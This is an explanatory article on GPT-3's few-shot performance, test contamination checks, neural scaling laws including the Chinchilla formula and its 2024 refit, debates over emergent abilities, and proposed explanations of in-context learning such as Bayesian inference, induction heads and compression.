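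GPT-3 became less accurate at arithmetic as the numbers got longer. With examples in the prompt, it got all the two-digit additions right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, and about 10% of the five-digit ones. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of anything harder. Although accuracy jumped between these two models, the loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew, a pattern known as a scaling law.

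GPT-3 could have memorized the sums. To check, the researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They also found 2 of their 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed sums written in other formats, but the model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. Memorization is harder to rule out for two-digit sums, because there are only 10,000 of them and the researchers did not search for them.

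The task in the last row of the table was to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Few web pages contain anything like it, and GPT-3 could rarely do it without examples, so the examples seem to have done more than identify a familiar task. Brown and colleagues could not say whether the model learns new tasks from a prompt or recognizes tasks from its training, and thought the answer might differ from task to task. They called the effect in-context learning, and other researchers have since proposed several explanations of it.

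*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a survey of the field from Stanford University, says that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to do tasks from a few examples or none, and that GPT-3 beat the best specially trained systems on some tasks but not all.

### Test questions in the training data

The training text of a model trained on much of the web may include the questions later used to test it. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug in their program left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To measure how this affected the results, they set aside every question in each test that shared roughly 13 words in a row with the training data, then compared the model's score on the remaining questions with its score on all of them.

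On a quarter of the tests, the method flagged more than half of the questions as overlapping with the training data. Most scores hardly changed when the researchers left out the flagged questions, and many of the matches were harmless. For three reading tests, the method flagged over 90% of the questions, but in every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage without the questions and answers. A quarter of the German-to-English test sentences also had matches, but these were mostly snippets of news in one language, without a translation.

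Some matches were real, including 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas, which appeared in the training data in a different format. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the Winograd questions with no match. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, its score on unmatched questions was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, even though it had much less room to memorize, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They marked both results with an asterisk. They also dropped several language-modelling tests because the training data contained almost all of their text.

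The researchers acknowledged that this method could miss the benefit of memorization if the remaining questions happened to be easier than the flagged ones. They thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out on so many tests. A search for exact matches also misses reworded questions. The check makes it hard to believe that GPT-3's results were mostly memorized, but it can't rule out that memorization raised a particular score.

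### Why next-token prediction won for open-ended use

GPT-3 scored well below the best fine-tuned system on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. It averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. A large version of BERT, with less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 labelled examples. On one SuperGLUE task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 got 49.4%, no better than chance.

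The advantage of a next-token model is that it can continue any text, so users can ask for a translation, a summary, a computer program or a reply and get it by the same procedure. BERT, by contrast, learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. To write a paragraph with it, a developer would have to decide in advance how many blanks to leave, then fill each one while its neighbours are still empty. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) says that models pretrained to predict the next token suit tasks similar to this training, such as dialogue and summarizing documents.

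Prompts also removed the need for a separate copy of the model for each task. A fine-tuned BERT has an output layer for one set of labels, so a new task needs new labels and more training, whereas a GPT-3 user types a different prompt. This matters most for tasks that nobody has collected data for, such as correcting the grammar of an email or using an invented word in a sentence. GPT-3 could do both after a few examples.

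Nobody had compared the two objectives at GPT-3's scale. Brown and colleagues chose next-token prediction partly because it makes generating text and calculating its probability simple, and they did not test models that read in both directions. They guessed that a model that did so would do better with fine-tuning, and that reading only from left to right might explain GPT-3's trouble comparing two sentences.

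"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested that prediction alone would probably not be enough. The loss treats every token as equally important, and the paper noted that a useful assistant might need to pursue goals as well as predict text. Its suggested remedies included learning the objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. OpenAI later used both in post-training.

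## Falling loss and the appearance of skills, 2020–2026

GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic jumped between its two largest versions, while the loss fell smoothly. Since 2020, researchers have become fairly good at predicting a model's loss before training. They are much worse at predicting its skills, and they disagree about whether skills appear suddenly or the tests only make it look that way.

### Power laws for the loss

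To find out what the loss depends on, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had plenty of data and training time, its loss depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

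This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The loss also followed power laws in the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and in compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network mattered little. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

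The formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually give a loss below the entropy of the text. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at some point but saw no sign of this in their data.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with the same compute, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. They advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the advice favors size even though the exponent for data is higher than the one for parameters. Most of the largest models of the next two years, like GPT-3, trained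 on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two.

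Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high. This made training on less data look less effective than it is.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points higher.

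They also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N^α is about 4,870 and D^β about 2,520, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94 nats per token.

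| Model and constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published constants | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, published constants | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 constants | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The last row uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Besiroglu's team had noticed that the originally published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the original study's other two methods implied about 20. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a figure and fitted the formula again. The new constants, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, imply about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early.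 Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice on how to divide compute.

The two sets of constants predict similar total losses for Chinchilla, but the part that better training could remove is 0.25 nats with the published constants and only 0.16 with the new ones. The entropy of text estimated from such formulas is therefore much less certain than the loss they predict.

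The table also shows that loss can be a poor guide to skills. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla did much better on exams.

### Abilities that seem to appear at a certain size

Small models seemed to lack some abilities altogether. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a typical graph, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

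"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples from earlier studies. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before the answer helped with mathematical problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance on the word-meaning task that GPT-3 had failed, even though PaLM, like GPT-3, processed text only from left to right.

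The model size at which an ability appears can change. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it, and within a year Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on MMLU. Wei and colleagues also warned that scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models that scored at chance. But they thought scoring could not fully explain the sudden appearance of abilities, because many of the tasks were multiple choice and didn't require the model to get a long answer exactly right.

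### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way tests are scored explains most of the jumps. Suppose a test counts a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

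| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 0.5 |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by 15 percentage points and the share of fully correct answers rises by 49. A model in the first row would probably score zero on a 100-question test, so it would seem to lack an ability that it has to a small degree. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real errors are not independent, but they expected the overall pattern to be similar.

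They tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the original scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergence. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the examples from BIG-Bench. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the right option the highest probability.

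The argument works well for arithmetic, but the jump still matters. A sum with one wrong digit is of little use to someone who needs the right answer, so a model can become useful suddenly even though its accuracy per token rises gradually. The argument also fails for tasks that small networks cannot do at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, so a different measure would not help a network with too few.

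### Thresholds in the loss

The loss may be a better guide than size to when abilities appear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave the models 12 tests. On each test, the results from models of different sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against the loss. A small model that had trained for a long time did about as well as a larger model with the same loss.

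On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. That figure applies only to this text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the predictions for Chinchilla.

To check whether scoring had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues looked at the probability that models gave to the right option on the two exam tests. It also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. But it can improve without the model learning any answers. With four options, a model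 that puts all its probability on a random guess averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned any answers.

The evidence for a threshold is therefore fairly strong for the exams but weaker for the mathematics problems, where the researchers counted only exactly correct answers.

### Skills learned one by one

The loss can fall smoothly even when each skill appears suddenly, if the loss is an average over many skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assumed that predicting text requires many separate facts and skills, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that training teaches the most frequently needed ones first.

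Suppose the share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and each missing skill adds the same amount of loss to each token that needs it. A model that has learned only the n most common skills then has extra loss from all the rarer ones, and this extra loss is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

For example, if α is 1, the shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The terms beyond the tenth add up to 0.095, and those beyond the twentieth to 0.049, so doubling the number of skills learned from 10 to 20 roughly halves the remaining loss. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the remaining loss follows a power law in N.

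Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that fits these assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one a network had to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular digits of a string was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law.

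Real language models fit the theory less neatly. The researchers measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Under the theory, this would mean most tokens depend on several skills. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the model's parameters in training, and many groups seemed to reflect a single skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is only weak support for the theory.

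The theory also predicts that if a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). This is always lower than α, the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. One possible reason is that skills depend on each other, while the theory treats them as independent. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

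### Predicting skills from the loss

Developers would like to train a few small models and predict from their losses how well a large one will do on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple formula based on the loss worked well for only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, moved erratically, showed no trend, got worse, or changed direction as the loss fell.

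Results also depended on details of the setup. The loss depends on which text researchers use to measure it, and switching from web pages to code could reverse which of two training sets seemed better. On a test of common sense, one study found that scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while another, which used different answer choices, found a clean trend. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from these two studies, so their 39% is not an estimate for tasks in general.

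Their results do not contradict the single curves that Du and colleagues found, because models with the same loss can perform alike even if the curve relating loss to performance is irregular. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same text had similar abilities when their losses matched, even if their architectures differed, but abilities did not always improve as the loss fell. The relationship between loss and performance also changes with the training text. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different mixtures of text can lead to different task performance for the same compute.

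More flexible methods predict accuracy better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It relies partly on past scores, which contain little information while a model is still scoring at chance.

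Chance also affects training itself. Most studies train one model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds. The seeds set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

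The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. There was also a real minimum size, since networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reset some of the final parameters at random. They then trained 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version on news articles mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format, and the others scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around the level of random guessing or better. Much of the jump from near 0% to 25% or more came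 from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question rather than from learning the subjects. The copies also shared most of their pretraining, so the experiment shows less about the role of chance in training than 80 separately trained models would.

### Pretraining scale in 2026

Following the Chinchilla advice gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but the advice doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Smaller models take less compute to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the advice suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the recommended number.

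Each additional training token lowers the loss by less. With the 2024 constants, increasing Chinchilla's training data from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens would lower its predicted loss by 0.044 nats, and unlimited data would lower it by only another 0.032. Developers would need a larger model or better text to lower it further.

Larger models also need more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that, to make the best use of compute, a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. These estimates are for models that use all their parameters on every token. The first figure is within the range of today's training sets, but the second is several times more text than developers commonly use.

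Developers can train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training, like GPT-3's, covered Wikipedia more than three times, but it used only about a fifth of the available news articles. The formula assumes that every token is new, so it can't be used to estimate how much a second pass helps. When a large model repeats too little data, it starts to fit the details of that text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this.

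Developers can also use existing models to write new training text, called synthetic text. How much it helps depends on its quality, which the formula does not measure separately. Quality can change the best balance between model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better.

Developers now use some of their compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining instead of for a larger pretraining run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the multi-step problem solving of recent models partly to this later training and partly to extra computation while they answer. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between the stages, so it is hard to tell how much of a new model's improvement comes from pretraining.

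## Explanations of why predicting text teaches general skills, 2021–2026

Scaling laws describe how the loss falls, but they don't explain why a model with a lower loss should have more skills. GPT-2's developers partly explained this by noting that people do tasks on web pages, so a model that can do the tasks predicts the pages better. But hardly any web page looks like a few-shot prompt, which strings together unrelated examples and leaves the last one unfinished. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several explanations of why models continue such prompts correctly, and of what else prediction can be expected to teach. Most of the evidence comes from theorems about idealized models and experiments on small networks.

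### Inferring a hidden task

Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers what the examples have in common, much as it infers what kind of document it is processing. Biographies often give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that can recognize a biography from its first sentence will predict the later sentences better, so training rewards this kind of inference.

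Xie and colleagues call the hidden property of a document its concept. An ideal predictor considers every possible concept and weights each one by how probable it is, given the text so far:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of a concept by how many times more likely the example is under that concept than under the others. Suppose the nationality task has a probability of 1% before any examples, and each example is 20 times more likely under it than under the other concepts. Suppose also that the task gives "Polish" a probability of 90%, and that the other concepts give it 1% on average.

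| Examples in the prompt | Odds of the task | Probability of the task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% | 16% |
| 2 | 400 to 99 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 99 | 99% | 89% |

Three examples are enough to make an unlikely task nearly certain.

Prompts differ from ordinary documents. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so these jumps count as evidence against the right concept. In the table, the factor of 20 might come from an example's words favouring the task by a factor of 100 and the jump counting against it by a factor of 5. Xie and colleagues proved that if, for every rival concept, the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the jumps, then the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they add evidence without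 adding jumps. If a rival concept is too similar to rule out, it also makes similar predictions, so confusing the two does little harm.

The proof makes three strong assumptions. The first is that every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and produces a token from each one. The second is that the language model fits the training distribution perfectly. The third is that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts in the training data.

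To test real networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples did not help. Learning from examples in the prompt also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

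Some of GPT-3's oddities also appeared in these small networks. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings accuracy was lower with one example than with none. The researchers suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar format lowers accuracy at first, and that further examples make up for it. They also report, on weaker evidence, that larger transformers learned better from examples even when their loss was no lower. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy rose from 81.2% with 12 layers to 84.7% with 16, but the margins of error overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 there was no gain.

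Later theorists dropped some of the assumptions. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a result for data from a mixture of N transformers, where the error is at most log(N)/τ for a context of τ tokens. A model needs enough evidence to tell the N candidates apart, and a longer context spreads the error it makes before then over more predictions.

The failure on new concepts is harder to reconcile with how language models behave. GPT-3 learned from examples to remove symbols inserted in a word, a task that must have been rare in its training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new tasks by recombining familiar operations, such as copying and reordering, but their theory doesn't cover this.

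### Induction heads

The Bayesian account describes what an ideal predictor would compute, but not how a transformer could compute it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The researchers had previously found pairs of heads in small models that work together to continue a repeated sequence.

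Suppose a story has mentioned "The Dursleys", which the tokenizer splits into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model has now reached "urs" for the second time. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at the first "leys" records that "urs" came before. A head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to positions that follow an earlier "urs", in this case the first "leys", and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

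Induction heads work on any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues identified them by running models on repeated random sequences. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and made the model more likely to output that token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve. Neither the rise nor the induction heads appeared in one-layer models,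 where no head can use the output of an earlier one.

The researchers compared the models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after this period. The models had become better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" up to that point in the text.

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the network. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

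new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. Keys now contain information about the previous token, so an induction head no longer needs help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of it.

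The evidence is much weaker for large models. The researchers didn't remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Other useful mechanisms might also form at the same time as induction heads, if all of them become possible once the network learns to combine its layers. The measure must also miss something that improves with size, because it was about 0.4 nats for models of very different sizes, whereas GPT-3 was much better than smaller models at learning a task from examples.

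Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models have induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such heads could help explain how a model translates a new sentence after seeing a few translated ones, which literal copying can't explain. The suggestion is plausible because they found heads that did both literal copying and more abstract pattern completion.

Later experiments isolated the mechanism in simpler networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a two-layer network had to label an item using labelled examples in its context. It first learned to pick one of the two labels in the context at random. Then its loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the second layer's heads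 were producing the answers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a minimal model to 19 numbers. Three of them grow large and together form an induction head, and the loss falls as they grow. The head forms slightly faster without the other 16.

### What the training data must be like

An induction head helps only if things recur within a text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind tested which properties of the data lead a network to learn from its context. They used images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labeled images, then a ninth for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the labels or find a matching character in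 the sequence.

To find out which it had done, the researchers showed the model two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The model could not have memorized these labels in training, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Networks learned to use the context only if the data met two conditions. Many sequences had to be "bursty", meaning that the character to be labelled had already appeared several times in the same sequence. The data also had to include many different characters, each rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and made the network worse at memorizing. In-context learning also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can have different meanings.

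In ordinary text, an unusual surname may appear twenty times in one article and in no other article for months. A model has little chance to memorize anything about the person, so it has to use the earlier mentions in the article.

Language models memorize facts and also learn from context, but most of Chan and colleagues' networks did only one. Both abilities appeared together when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the most common character appeared ten times as often as the tenth most common. The network memorized the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same rule. The researchers caution that the best balance may depend on training details.

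Chan and colleagues found that their networks could label new characters, and they present this as evidence against the view that models only draw on their training data. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on new concepts, but the two results are compatible, because Chan's test used new characters in a familiar task, while Xie's used entirely new patterns.

The studies also seem to disagree about architecture. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance in Chan and colleagues' experiments, but LSTMs did better than transformers in Xie and colleagues'. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the best transformer. Xie and colleagues think LSTMs did well because they resemble the process that generated the documents. Chan's task required the network to retrieve a particular item from the sequence. Attention does this directly,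 but a recurrent network can do it only if its memory has kept the item.

Chan and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the final label, so the same conditions may not apply to next-token prediction on text. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports that language models trained on burstier text were also better at in-context learning, but suggests that fewer distractions in the text could also explain this. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, and sequences with fewer unrelated documents are both burstier and less distracting. Duplicated text also raises burstiness, but it can make a model worse.

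### Prediction as compression

Another explanation starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. Shannon's guessing game already relied on this, since the guesser's identical twin could reconstruct a passage from the number of guesses each letter took. Arithmetic coding similarly uses a model's probabilities to encode text in a form from which it can be reconstructed.

In the earlier example, "Mary had a little", the model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. An encoder can divide the interval from 0 to 1 among all the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so that "had" gets half of it. It then divides that half in the same way, and "a" gets a tenth of it. "Little" gets 80% of that tenth, a section 0.04 wide. Someone with the same model can recover the three words from any number in this section, and writing down such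 a number takes about −log₂ 0.04, or 4.64 bits, plus at most two bits for rounding. The 4.64 bits are the model's total loss on the three words, so a model with a lower loss compresses text into a smaller file.

Compression could explain why predicting text teaches general skills, because a rule often takes less space to store than the cases it covers. If a corpus contains many sums such as 1274 + 3518 = 4792, a compressor that cannot add needs about 13 bits for the four digits of each answer, while one that can add needs almost none. A compressor could store the answers instead, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a procedure for addition takes up far less space.

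*Language Modeling Is Compression*, a 2023 paper by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, showed that language models can compress more than text. Chinchilla compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and pieces of speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Chinchilla had trained mostly on text, so this suggests that it can use the context to find regularities in very different kinds of data. The figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which is far larger than the files it compressed.

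In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that compressed new text into fewer bits had higher average scores, and the relationship was almost linear. But Lourie and colleagues found that scores on single tasks often don't follow the loss in any simple way. The correlation also doesn't show that compression causes the skills, because better developers may produce models that are better at both compression and the benchmarks.

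The larger problem is that compressing text well just means having a low loss, measured in different units. The argument about addition also has to assume that training finds the short rule rather than the long list. Training doesn't directly make a model compact, because developers fix the number of parameters beforehand.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, proved something related about performance on new text. They assume that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The expected gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on the training text is then at most

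C · √(τ · I / 2M)

where M is the number of training tokens and I measures how much the parameters reveal about the particular text the model trained on. C grows with the length of the context, and τ is larger when the text depends on its past for longer. If I stays the same, four times as much text halves the bound. A model that has learned rules and little else about its training text should therefore do nearly as well on new text. But the bound covers only new text from the same source, so it says nothing about new tasks.

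### A theorem about passing tests

Cao and Vempala connected low loss to skills more directly. They considered yes-or-no tests of the k tokens that follow a passage. A test might check whether a line of algebra follows from the one before it. A test's advantage is the share of the model's continuations that it flags as wrong, minus the share of real continuations that it flags. If it flags 12% of the model's lines and 2% of the lines in the training text, its advantage is 0.1.

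An older kind of bound limits the advantage to √(kδ/2), where δ is the model's loss minus the entropy of the text, in nats per token. This is of little use for real models. The scaling formula with the 2024 constants gives a δ of about 0.16 for Chinchilla, so when k is 13 or more, the bound is above 1, the maximum possible advantage.

Cao and Vempala avoid this problem by asking what would happen if a successful test existed. Anyone who had the test could use it to improve the model. For a test d that returns 1 for a flagged continuation s and 0 otherwise, with advantage a, the improved model is

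q′(s | prefix) = q(s | prefix) · e^(−a·d(s)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the probability of each flagged continuation is multiplied by e^(−0.1), about 0.905, before rescaling. The share of flagged lines falls from 12% to 11%. The new model applies this correction to one block of k tokens after another, and its loss is lower by at least a²/4k nats per token. With an advantage of 0.1 and k of 50, that is 0.00005 nats. The step is called boosting, and it makes the network only slightly larger.

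Suppose that training has found the network with the lowest loss for its size, and that the best network of the next size up is hardly any better. Then no small test can have a large advantage, because boosting with that test would have produced a better network. This holds even if nobody knows what the test is or includes it in the training.

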